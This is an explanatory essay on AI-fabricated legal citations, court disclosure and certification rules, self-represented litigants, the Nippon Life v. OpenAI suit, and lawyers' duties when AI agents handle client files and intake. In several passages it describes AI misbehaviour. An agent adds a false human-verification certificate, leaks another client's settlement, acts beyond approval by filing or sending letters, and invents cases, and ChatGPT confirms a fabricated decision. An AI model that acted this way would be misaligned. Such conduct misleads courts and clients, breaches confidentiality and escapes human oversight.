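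Some lawyers have repeated the offence after a court caught them. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado judge fined the lead lawyer and his firm $3,000 in July 2025 over a document with nearly thirty defective citations. In May 2026 the judge fined them another $5,000 for misdescribing a case in a later brief. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who repeated the mistake after promising not to. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court ordered a lawyer, apparently the same one, to pay $17,200 and restricted his future filings.

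A small fine may not deter lawyers from skipping checks. Suppose Ruth, the lawyer who uses an agent to draft her briefs, needs two hours to check the twelve cases in one brief, and her time is worth $300 an hour. Skipping the check saves her $600. A $5,000 fine outweighs that saving only if she thinks the chance of being fined is above 12%. For a bill the size of the one in *Couvrette*, a chance of about 0.5% would be enough. Suspension would cost her more than most fines, and so would the publicity.

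But few of these lawyers seem to have weighed the consequences. They trusted the draft, and the threat of punishment works poorly on someone who believes that this particular brief is fine. Aarons said that he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate, and a justice asked him whether he ever watched the news. Rollo led his firm's training on AI, so he almost certainly knew the risk.

Better models may make it harder to get lawyers to check their filings. As models invent fewer cases, an unchecked brief becomes less likely to contain an error, so Ruth is less likely to be fined and has less reason to check. After fifty clean drafts, she would still have to read the fifty-first as carefully as the first, and any mistake in it is more likely than before to be a real case that doesn't support her argument.

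## Must a filer tell the court that AI was used?

Whether a filer must tell the court that AI was used depends on the court and, in American federal trial courts, often on the individual judge. As a penalty, the Ninth Circuit required the immigration firm in *Lnu* to do so for two years. No national American rule requires other lawyers to do so.

Courts have taken three approaches. Some require *disclosure*, meaning the filer must say that they used AI. Others require a human to check the document, and often also require *certification*, a signed statement that someone did. The rest have no special rule and rely on existing duties such as those in Rule 11. The first two approaches overlap, because courts that require disclosure usually require a check as well.

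### A notice on the first page

Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) requires filers in the Kansas court to disclose AI-generated material to the court and the other side in a notice "clearly marked on the first page of the document". They must also check the material against printed law reports, a traditional legal database or another reliable source, and certify that they have done so. Lawyers and self-represented litigants who break the rule may face sanctions. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that a federal judge with a similar policy was more specific about sanctions, mentioning fines and referral to the state bar.

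Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado also requires a statement from people who did not use AI. Under her *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025), every filing before her must include a statement on whether anyone used generative AI, signed by everyone who helped draft the filing. If they used it, they must certify that a human reviewed the AI's wording for accuracy, even if somebody later edited it. To hide AI use, a filer in Wang's court would have to sign a false statement, which is riskier and easier to punish than leaving out the notice, as a filer could in Shawnee County.

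Judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, adopted their disclosure rule after the *Payne* murder case in another county. The prosecutor there had used AI to draft briefs and a *proposed order*, which is a ruling that a lawyer prepares for the judge to sign. The trial court's order cited nonexistent cases. *Payne* is a good argument for disclosure because a notice on the proposed order might have prompted the judge to check it before signing it.

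WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) reports that anyone who uses AI to "prepare, draft or review" a filing in Cherokee County must disclose this and certify that their citations are accurate. The word "review" in the rule seems to cover a lawyer who writes a brief herself and then has software check it for mistakes. Her brief would need the same kind of notice as one an agent wrote from start to finish.

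### A human check

The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, does not require filers to disclose that they used AI. Under its *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, however, the filer must ensure that "a person responsible for the document" has verified anything that AI produced or modified. The penalties in the court's *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* include striking the document, a finding of contempt, and waiver, which means that the court treats the affected argument as abandoned. Waiver could be the harshest penalty, because a defendant might lose a good argument through his lawyer's carelessness and stay in prison.

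The Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Oklahoma, Colorado, Kansas and three other states, has gone further. Lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. If they don't comply, the court can treat the issue as waived, strike the document, or dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision below. It can also fine them or make them pay some of their opponent's legal fees. The court invited comments on its draft rules on 18 September 2026, published the final version on 20 November, and will apply it from 1 January 2027, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules*.

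The September draft would have made the Tenth Circuit the first of the 13 federal appeals courts with a separate AI requirement, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The draft also required a human to check the legal analysis. Henderson's summary of the final rule mentions only authorities and quotations. If the certificate is that narrow, a lawyer could truthfully sign it after citing a real case for something it never decided, as Sethi cited *Singh v. Gonzales*.

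The draft applied only to documents prepared with AI, so anyone who signed the certificate would also have revealed that they had used AI. To keep AI use private, a court would have to require the same certificate from every filer.

In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as the UNC Law Library quotes them. Those words don't mention AI, so the rule seems to apply whether or not a filer used it, and the court doesn't have to define AI. The rule would cover the lawyer in *Cassata*, who said she had copied her fake cases from somebody else's brief.

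Connecticut's judges followed in June with a rule for lawyers and self-represented litigants. It covers AI-generated evidence as well as citations, and the judges threatened to end the cases of people who ignore it, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Pennsylvania may adopt a rule next. A committee advising the state's Supreme Court wants to keep "inaccurate, misleading, or fabricated information" out of filings, according to Couloumbis (2026) in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*. New York's courts have asked for comments on a proposed rule about preparing court documents with AI, according to the Asian American Bar Association of New York's notice, *Request for Public Comment from NY Courts on Proposed Rule Changes*.

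### No special rule

The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate long before the Tenth and decided against it. The proposed rule would have required lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting or that any text it generated had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*; wording quoted in Strench, 2023). If the certificate was false, the court could have struck the document or imposed sanctions.

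Lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough, and in 2024 the court dropped the idea. It later fined the lawyer in *Fletcher* without a special rule.

Some trial judges in the same circuit have issued only reminders. Law360 reports that Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, in the Southern District of Texas, tells filers that under Rule 11 the person who signs a paper "remains fully responsible for its content", even if AI drafted it. The usual Rule 11 penalties therefore apply.

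But the Fifth Circuit's decision doesn't bind its trial courts. The Northern District of Texas requires a notice on the first page of a brief prepared with generative AI. In the Eastern District, a rule on verifying AI output once applied only to self-represented litigants, but the court planned to extend it to everyone, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. A lawyer who used AI in the same way on three briefs could therefore need a notice in the Northern District and a documented check in the Eastern District, while her signature might be enough in the Southern District.

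### Why there is no national rule

A national rule would probably belong in Rule 11, but the federal judiciary has not proposed changing it. The proposals now open for comment cover four other civil rules, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026). Barksdale's suggested certification would therefore have to wait for a later round. A proposal published in August 2027 is unlikely to take effect before December 2029, because it must pass through several committees, the Supreme Court and a waiting period in Congress.

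The judiciary has focused more on AI evidence than on AI filings. In 2025 a committee proposed Evidence Rule 707, which would have judges test AI-generated evidence for reliability, much as they test expert testimony. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* listed AI evidence among the most contentious topics in a round of about a dozen proposals, which drew 400 letters. Rule 707 is not one of the two evidence rules in the current proposals.

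Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the judiciary's main AI project. It gives three reasons: the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. A rule on filings would face the same three problems. If the committees defined AI in 2027, their definition would be at least two years old when it took effect.

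### England, Canada and Australia

Lawyers in English courts have no general duty to disclose that they used AI. According to official guidance for judges in England and Wales, a lawyer who uses AI responsibly usually has no reason to mention it, though a judge may ask whether she has verified her research. *Ayinde* likewise rested on duties that lawyers already had. In early 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted on keeping this approach for documents that a named lawyer takes responsibility for. For trial witness statements, however, it proposed requiring a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate their content.

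There is good reason to treat witnesses differently. A judge can't look up what a witness remembers the way she can look up a case, so if AI is used to improve the wording of a witness's statement, no trace of the original may remain.

Australia has no single rule, but the Supreme Court of New South Wales adopted a similar one in a practice note that took effect in February 2025. The court barred people from using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements, and required affidavits to state that it had not been used that way. Lawyers could still use AI for written submissions if they stated in the document that they had verified that each citation existed, was accurate and was relevant to the case. They could not rely on AI alone to verify this. The Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines put more weight on openness and encourage parties to tell each other about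 their use of AI.

Canada's Federal Court has required disclosure since December 2023. If AI generated any content in a document prepared for a case, the filer must declare this in the first paragraph. Under a revised notice from May 2024, a filer need not declare AI that only criticised a human's draft or suggested changes, provided the human considered the suggestions and made the changes herself. Under this rule, the lawyer in Cherokee County who used software to look for mistakes would not have to declare it.

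### Does disclosure help the judge?

Supporters of disclosure argue that it helps busy courts decide which filings to check for errors. How well this works depends on who discloses. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings, of which 300 involve AI, and 10 of those 300 contain an invented case. A clerk has time to check 100 filings. If she picks at random from all 1,000, she will find one of the ten on average. If all 300 filers disclose and she picks only from their filings, she will find about three on average.

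Now suppose only 60 people disclose, mostly careful ones, and their filings contain one invented case. The clerk checks all 60 filings and then 40 of the others, and finds 1.4 invented cases on average. Disclosure has barely helped, and she has spent most of her time on filers who were honest with the court. Software can now check whether every citation in every filing exists, which makes a notice even less useful. A notice would still help with real cases that a filing misdescribes, because those take longer to find.

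Critics also say that special AI rules duplicate existing duties. They are largely right about punishment. The Tenth Circuit (2025) had already used an appellant's misuse of generative AI as an alternative ground for dismissing an appeal, *Moore v. City of Del City*, and needed no special rule to do so. InternetUA reports that the court's clerk, Christopher Wolpert, accepted that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said that the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that broke the rules.

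A certificate may work better as a reminder than as a threat. A sentence about checking every quotation might prompt a lawyer who trusts her draft to check it anyway, or she might sign the certificate as routinely as she signs everything else. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois withdrew his AI order after almost a year because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

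A certificate requirement can't remind a filer to check her authorities if she never reads it. Suppose Ruth lets her agent prepare and file a brief in the Tenth Circuit. The agent may find that the court requires a certificate and add one stating that a human has verified every authority. Ruth would then answer for a false certificate as well as for any false citations. A court that wants the certificate to work when agents prepare filings should probably require the human filer to complete it herself, although a clerk would have trouble telling whether she had.

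AI rules also go out of date quickly. The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re* (2025), a general order on AI in court papers, gives Google Bard as an example of a generative AI platform, though Google had renamed it Gemini 19 months earlier. An outdated exception can do more harm. In 2024 the federal court for the Western District of North Carolina told lawyers to certify that they had not used AI for research, except for AI built into standard services such as Westlaw and Lexis. Those services now have their own generative tools, and legal research tools also hallucinate.

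Broad definitions of AI avoid becoming outdated but cover too much. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025) defines AI as "any technology that simulates human intelligence", including systems that generate text, recommendations or predictions. Read literally, this covers a phone that suggests the next word. If nearly everyone has to disclose under such a definition, the judge learns nothing from the notice. Florida's wording has neither problem, which is the best argument for having filers certify their citations rather than disclose the tools they used.

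Disclosure may also prejudice the filer. A judge may take her argument less seriously because a machine helped to write it, and she would probably never find out. A careful lawyer has less to fear from closer checking of her citations, which is the purpose of the notice. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that one litigant has raised a constitutional objection to compelled AI disclosure in the Colorado federal court. The objection seems weak, because courts already require filers to state many things about their documents, including the word count.

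### Do filers comply?

There is little evidence on how often filers comply, because judges mostly discover undisclosed AI use when a filing contains something false. A lawyer who ignores a disclosure rule but checks her citations is unlikely to be noticed. Yeary (2026) cites two decisions from December 2025 involving the disclosure rule of Judge Vernon Broderick in New York, one of which warned a litigant that the rule also applies to people without lawyers. Such decisions show that some people need reminding of the rule, but not what share of filers follow it.

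Canada's Federal Court reportedly received only a handful of AI declarations among nearly 28,000 filings in 2024, the first full year it required them. If even 1% of those filings had contained AI-generated content, the court should have received about 280 declarations. Some filers will have used AI only in ways that need no declaration, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size.

Small penalties may be part of the reason some filers don't declare their use of AI. In *Hussein*, a Canadian immigration case from 2025, a lawyer relied on an AI research tool without declaring it and cited cases that did not exist. The Federal Court ordered him to pay 100 Canadian dollars in costs.

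Nobody seems to have tested whether courts with certification rules receive fewer false citations than courts without them. The Tenth Circuit's rule will make a rough comparison possible from January. Better models should reduce hallucinations everywhere, so a fall in the Tenth Circuit's false citations during 2027 would prove little about the rule unless they fell faster there than in the Fifth Circuit.

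## What if the person has no lawyer?

A person who signs a court filing without a lawyer makes the same promises a lawyer would, but judges usually warn her before punishing her.

### What the signature certifies

Federal Rule 11 requires a party who has no lawyer to sign each paper personally. Her signature certifies the same four things as a lawyer's, after an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances", which include her lack of legal training. Shah and Levy explain in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) that federal courts have read such parties' papers charitably since the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Haines v. Kerner*, and often overlook technical defects.

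A judge might therefore excuse a layperson who misunderstood a difficult precedent. Citing a case that doesn't exist is harder to excuse, because anyone can look up a case name for free. But a layperson may not know to check. RumbergerKirk's *Sounding Right, Being Wrong* quotes a Florida appeal judge, Lott, who wrote that people without lawyers don't appreciate "how or why a response might not be right". Not knowing this is a fair excuse for a first mistake, but a weak one after a judge has explained the problem.

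### From a warning to dismissal

Many people without lawyers get only a warning. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in New York's state courts over a year, six of them involving people without lawyers, and found no large fines on non-lawyers. *Fla. Appeals Panel Turns Poetic In Warning About AI Misuse* (Arnold, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court admonished a man in March 2026 for invented citations and quoted an AI-generated limerick.

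People who ignore a warning do worse. Paul Kimmel was defending himself against a tax-services company in Michigan when Chief Judge Hala Jarbou warned him, in August 2025, to verify his citations. His next filings still cited dozens of fake or misrepresented cases. He denied using AI and blamed editing errors and search-engine summaries, in a response that also contained misleading citations. In a decision that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025), Jarbou fined him $100 for each of 29 false citations and said she would double the rate next time. The lawyers in *Couvrette* had to pay $500 for each invented case; Kimmel's rate was lower because he was not a lawyer.

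Eliott Williamson sued two credit-reporting companies in Florida. When they pointed out that many of the cases he cited did not exist, he called the errors "inconsequential". A magistrate judge told him at a hearing that she was close to dismissing the case, but she let him continue. Within a month he had cited more nonexistent cases. At a second hearing he admitted finding them with AI, and then he carried on as before. The trial court dismissed all his claims with prejudice, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in May (*Williamson v. TransUnion LLC*, 2026). The decision gives only limited support for dismissing a case over fake citations alone, because Williamson had also misrepresented facts and broken many other rules, and he didn't challenge the dismissal until his reply brief, which was too late.

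Courts can also restrict future filings. On 18 November 2026 a Florida appeals court told its clerk to reject any further filings from Willie Joe Jones unless a lawyer in good standing signs them. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that Jones had filed more than 70 documents in a trial court since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. Jones was a disbarred lawyer, so he had little claim to the allowances made for laypeople. The same order against someone who couldn't afford a lawyer would, in practice, shut that person out of that court.

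Self-represented litigants have never been guaranteed leniency. In June 2023, eight days before the *Mata* decision, a Maine court dismissed one's complaint over fabricated cases and made the litigant pay the other side's fees, according to Charlotin's database.

### Speaking for yourself and speaking for a friend

American states forbid the *unauthorised practice of law*, which means doing legal work for other people without a licence. Each state has its own definition of what counts. Nippon Life (2026), an insurer whose lawsuit relies partly on this ban, cites a 1933 decision in which the Illinois Supreme Court said that practising law includes preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients" on legal matters.

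The ban doesn't stop people from representing themselves, a right that dates from 1789 in federal civil cases (Shah and Levy). The usual justification is that someone who argues her own case badly has chosen that risk, whereas a client may be unable to tell whether her representative is any good. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a brief signed by a plaintiff's unlicensed agent. It considered the licence a protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders" (quoted in Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

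Licensing also limits competition. In Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, the law professor David Engstrom accepts that bad legal services harm consumers, but warns that licensing can become a way to protect lawyers' earnings.

An AI agent that drafts and files a claim does work that the Illinois definition of legal practice covers. But under the Illinois statute, "no person" may practise without a licence, and software isn't a person. If anyone has practised law unlawfully, it must be the company behind the agent.

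It makes sense to call the agent a tool if Dana uses it much like a book of legal forms, reading its draft and filing the claim herself. It makes less sense if the agent types her name and files a document she has never seen, because the federal rule requires her to sign personally. In *Andre v. Warden*, a judge in the District of Connecticut suspected in 2025 that a lawyer was secretly helping a self-represented man, because his papers were unusually well written and carried electronic images of his signature. Papers from an agent could easily have both features.

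Dana has to answer for the filing under either label. If the agent is a tool, she has put her name to a filing without reading it. If it is an unlicensed representative, the court can refuse the filing, as in *Robb*, and she still has to explain how it came to be filed.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon Life over disability benefits. She settled in January 2024, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice. A year later she wanted to reopen it, and her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to Nippon Life's complaint, she uploaded his letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion that ChatGPT had drafted to reopen the case. A judge denied it, finding that she simply had "second thoughts" about the settlement. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit.

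Nippon Life's counts add up to 88 motions, notices and other papers in the two lawsuits by March 2026, excluding one duplicate. It says ChatGPT helped write all of them. One cited a federal decision that did not exist, and when Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about the decision, ChatGPT supplied a summary.

On 4 March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in a federal court in Chicago. It alleges that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court's procedures and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000, roughly what the filings cost it, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

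OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). The company calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and says the software cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of the claims require. Nippon Life replies that the knowledge and intent were OpenAI's, because OpenAI trained the model and monitors users' chats. The case was still pending on 9 October.

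Kalish thinks OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too" by praising ChatGPT's legal work while calling it a mere predictor of words. This is a little unfair, since a legal self-help book can be useful without practising law. But a book can't read a woman's letter from her lawyer and tell her not to trust him. Kalish points out that a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. That makes the licensing claim more serious than OpenAI suggests. However, Nippon Life chose an awkward statute for it, relying on the Illinois act written for unlicensed individuals rather than a 1917 act that bans corporations from providing legal services.

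The claim about the settlement looks weaker. Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew of the agreement, and Dela Torre had told only ChatGPT about it. Automated monitoring doesn't mean that anyone at the company knew. The National Law Review observes that the court can decide the abuse-of-process claim without deciding whether software can practise law. But the cases Nippon Life cites extend liability to people who knowingly took part, so it would have to prove OpenAI's knowledge for that claim too.

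In October 2025 OpenAI changed its terms to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Nippon Life treats the delay in making that change as evidence of complicity. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that disclaimers are irrelevant, and that whether a company is giving legal information or practising law depends on how it designs its system. That seems the better test, since a contract term does little if the software keeps drafting motions. Whatever the court decides about OpenAI, Dela Torre remains answerable for what she filed.

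### The avatar in the New York appeal

On 26 March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was 74 and had no lawyer, appeared before a New York appeals court in a dispute with a former employer. The judges had allowed him to accompany his argument with a prerecorded video. In it, a younger man began to address them, and a judge asked who he was. Dewald said he had generated the man with AI. The court stopped the video within seconds. "I don't appreciate being misled," Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels told him, as eWeek reported.

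Neumeister (2025) reported in *A man who used an AI avatar in court* that Dewald thought the avatar would present his argument well. According to Shibu (2025), he wanted a polished delivery without stammers or pauses. He then had to argue in person, stammering and reading from his phone, according to the Deccan Herald. He later apologised.

Manzanet-Daniels complained that Dewald should have told the court about the avatar when he asked to show a video. She objected to the surprise, not to unlicensed representation. The recording is easy to treat as a tool because Dewald could have watched all of it beforehand. If an avatar had answered the judges' questions live, it would have been choosing his arguments and would have looked much more like an unlicensed advocate.

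### Access to justice and its costs

Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) estimates that there are 20 million civil cases a year in the United States and that at least one side has no lawyer in 75% of them. Many cases concern evictions or debts, and many defendants lose by default because they don't appear. Engstrom argues that policymakers should consider the value of an imperfect tool to people who cannot afford anything better. A tenant facing eviction is probably better off filing a clumsy AI-drafted answer to the lawsuit than filing no answer.

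The evidence on people who *start* cases is less encouraging. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share from plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% after it. In two large categories of case, courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that showed signs of AI drafting, against 53.6% of comparable ones that didn't. The AI-flagged complaints contained more citations but won no more often. The higher dismissal rate may reflect weak claims that people would have dropped without AI's help, rather than damage AI did to their cases.

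Courts have more to read as a result. Shah and Levy found that in the spring of 2025, cases brought without lawyers generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before the AI boom. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of cases. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the paper can't prove AI is driving the rise in cases. Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown causation, but the long stability before 2022 makes another explanation hard to find. AI is also appearing in state courts, which handle most cases. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that a Stanford study found signs of AI in over a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties.

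Opponents also pay, since American litigants usually bear their own legal fees even when they win. If Nippon Life's figures are right, each of Dela Torre's papers cost it about $3,400. Few people without lawyers could once have managed the work of writing 88 court papers. An agent removes that limit, but a judge still has to read everything. Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

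A cap on the number of filings therefore seems fairer than a ban on AI. A judge could let a person use any software but require permission for a sixth motion. The tenant could then still file her answer, and Nippon Life would avoid most of its bill.

### Dana's claim for $2,400

The invented decision on late payment probably wouldn't defeat Dana's small-claims case. Her former client owes her the money, and small-claims judges mostly look at invoices and messages, not precedents. She could delete the citation without weakening her case.

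It is less clear whether she authorised the claim, since "take the next step" could have meant a third reminder. She might say she never signed it. Under a rule like the federal one, the court would let her fix a missing signature by signing promptly, but she would then be vouching for everything in the document. She should read it first, take out the fake case, and tell the court and her former client that the case doesn't exist. If she never wanted to sue, she can withdraw the claim and will probably lose only the filing fee.

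The most likely penalty is a warning. One false citation would cost her $100 at Kimmel's rate. A dismissal with prejudice would cost her the whole $2,400, but Williamson lost his case only after two hearings and many more bad filings.

Dana faces a bigger risk if the warning arrives by email. With the approval prompts off, the agent might reply to the court and cite another invented case before she knows that a judge has written to her.

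## What must clients be told, and what may an agent say to them?

American professionals don't have to tell their clients about every use of AI. Lawyers must tell a client when AI puts the client's secrets at risk or influences an important decision. Clinics in California must tell a patient when AI writes to her about her health and no licensed professional reads the message. An agent may generally book appointments and answer simple questions, but under the guidance for lawyers and tax advisers, a human should check anything that amounts to advice.

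Clients are easier to mislead than courts. In court, an opponent has good reason to look up the cases in a brief, but Dana's client was paying her so that he wouldn't have to work out his own refund.

### When a lawyer must mention AI

The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 treats telling a client about AI and getting the client's consent as separate duties. A lawyer must disclose her use of AI if the client asks. She must raise the subject herself if AI affects the basis of her fee or if its output will influence a significant decision, such as when she uses it to predict the outcome of a trial. She doesn't need consent if she only uses AI to brainstorm and enters nothing about the case.

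The lawyer does need the client's *informed consent* before she puts information about the case into a self-learning tool, which keeps learning from what its users type and might later reveal the information to somebody else. According to the opinion, a general clause in the engagement letter, the contract between lawyer and client, is not enough. The lawyer must give the client her "best judgment about why the GAI tool is being used" (GAI means generative AI), a phrase that the Illinois ARDC, the state's regulator of lawyers, quotes in its own guide. She must also tell the client what information the tool will receive, how others could use it against the client, and what the client gains from the risk.

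Suppose Dana hires Ruth to recover her $2,400, and Ruth's standard letter includes the clause "the firm may use AI tools". Dana's invoices name her other clients and show what they pay her. She can't tell from the clause that a tool will read the invoices, or whether its developer will keep them, so she can't judge the risk she is accepting. A useful clause would name the tool, list what it can open and give her the option to refuse.

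The Illinois regulator doubts that lawyers can always offer that choice, because software companies now build AI into ordinary office programs and a firm may be unable to switch it off. The regulator encourages lawyers in that position to rely on the safeguards in business versions of the software. That argument is fair for a word processor that suggests sentences but weak for an agent, because somebody at the firm has to decide to connect an agent to the files.

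California's updated guidance, which the state bar's trustees approved on 14 May 2026 (State Bar of California, *Ethics Opinions*), is less definite about disclosure. A lawyer "must consider" telling the client that she intends to use AI, how she will use it, and what the benefits and risks are. The 2023 version said "should consider", so the duty is firmer, but a lawyer can still consider disclosure and say nothing. She has less discretion when an agent talks to the client, because the State Bar also expects lawyers to ensure that clients understand who is giving them legal advice. A client who receives an agent's answers under Ruth's name would not understand who is advising them.

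In California, a fee agreement should explain how much AI affects the lawyer's rates. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for the time she actually spent, and she can't mark up the cost of an AI tool without the client's informed written consent.

### Agents with access to files

A chatbot has only the information a lawyer types or uploads, but an agent may have standing access to a firm's email, calendar and client files. It can therefore leak one client's information while working for another. Suppose Ruth's agent is negotiating with an insurer for an injured cyclist. It finds in the firm's files that another client accepted $40,000 from the same insurer, and it mentions this in an email to strengthen its argument. Even if the statement is true, Ruth has broken her duty of confidentiality to the other client and can't undo the disclosure.

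California's guidance tells lawyers to limit what an agent can open and to monitor the agent. An agent that could read only the cyclist's folder could not have found the other settlement. The state also requires a human to review client information before an agent sends it out. That review would help if the firm had given the agent too much access, as long as the reviewer recognised where the $40,000 came from. A reviewer who had never worked on the other case might see nothing wrong with the figure, so limiting access is probably more reliable.

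The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) makes the need for client consent depend partly on how sensitive the information is. Clients may also forbid particular tools. The opinion also says that a lawyer can breach confidentiality without meaning to reveal anything, if she intended the act that revealed it. That test is simple to apply when a lawyer emails the wrong attachment, but harder when an agent sends it, because the lawyer may have intended only to turn the agent on. A disciplinary panel could still rely on her separate duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent leaks, which she would plainly not meet if she gave an agent unrestricted access with no human review.

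### Oregon's opinion on client intake

Many law firms already use chatbots on their websites for client intake, the stage at which a firm talks to people who may want to hire it. In February 2026 the Oregon State Bar approved Formal Opinion 2026-208, *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications*, which gives the answer "Yes, qualified" on whether lawyers may use chatbots and AI agents to communicate with clients and potential clients.

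The opinion describes a lawyer who gives an agent the goal "engage a person to become a client". The agent splits the work among several smaller agents. One gathers information and another drafts an engagement letter. If the software calculates that sending the letter would further the goal, it might do so without consulting the lawyer.

In Oregon, whether someone is a client depends on what that person reasonably believes. A woman who receives an engagement letter from a law firm could well believe that the firm represents her, even if none of its lawyers has heard of her. If she has a month left to sue over a car accident and misses the deadline because she is waiting for the firm to act, the firm may face a malpractice claim.

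The Oregon State Bar recommends clear disclaimers, but a website disclaimer does little if the firm's agent then sends a letter that contradicts it. A more useful recommendation is that the software notify a lawyer of each conversation. The lawyer or a trained staff member can then promptly check whether the person may think she is a client, and either take the case or tell her that the firm won't.

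An agent could also mislead people about the lawyer's experience or past results. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, on the Washington bar's blog NWSidebar, adds that it could guarantee success or promise services the firm can't deliver. Another danger is that the agent gives legal advice, which it has no licence to do. The National Law Review reports a similar warning from Alabama's bar, which gives the example of a chatbot that offers specific advice without lawyer review and without saying that it isn't a lawyer.

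Lawyers may not solicit work from someone whose emotional state prevents her from making a reasonable decision. A receptionist would notice if a caller whose husband died that morning could hardly speak, but a chatbot might keep asking for her insurance details. An agent can also learn too much. If a wife tells it where she keeps her savings, the firm may be unable to represent her husband in the divorce, even if she never hires the firm. It would be safer for the agent to ask for both spouses' names and check them against the firm's clients before asking anything else.

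The opinion draws on Oregon's rule about supervising nonlawyers. NWSidebar reads it as applying that rule to the company that provides the chatbot, not to the AI itself. Most of the text supports this reading, including its advice that lawyers check the vendor's references, security policies and hiring practices, and look into any other companies whose software the product relies on. But the opinion later cites the same rule as a reason for lawyers to approve an agent's autonomous actions, so it doesn't fully separate the company from the AI. The distinction matters in practice because a lawyer can demand contract terms from a company but not from a model. Even a lawyer who chooses a good vendor remains responsible for what the chatbot tells people.

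Oregon's opinion is less strict about the timing of a lawyer's review than courts are for filings. It calls for a lawyer to review all of a chatbot's communications so that she can promptly correct any mistakes, which allows the chatbot to send messages before she reads them. For an agent that can send letters and emails by itself, the opinion calls prior approval "prudent". A chat message doesn't need a signature, and a false one may go uncorrected for a few hours until someone reviews it.

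NWSidebar notes that the opinion leaves open what happens if the agent quotes a fee. If a firm's agent offers to handle a divorce for $900 and a customer with no reason to suspect a mistake accepts, the ordinary rules of attribution probably bind the firm, unless the state's rules on fee agreements require something more.

### AI-written messages to patients

California has a more precise rule for medicine. Since 1 January 2025, according to the *Journal of Medical Regulation*'s *State Member Board Briefs* (2025), health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices have had to tell patients when generative AI writes to them about their health. Under the text of the law, in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, a letter or email must carry the notice prominently at the beginning, and an online chat or a video must display it throughout. In an audio message or call, the patient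 must hear it at the start and at the end. Each communication must also explain how to reach a human.

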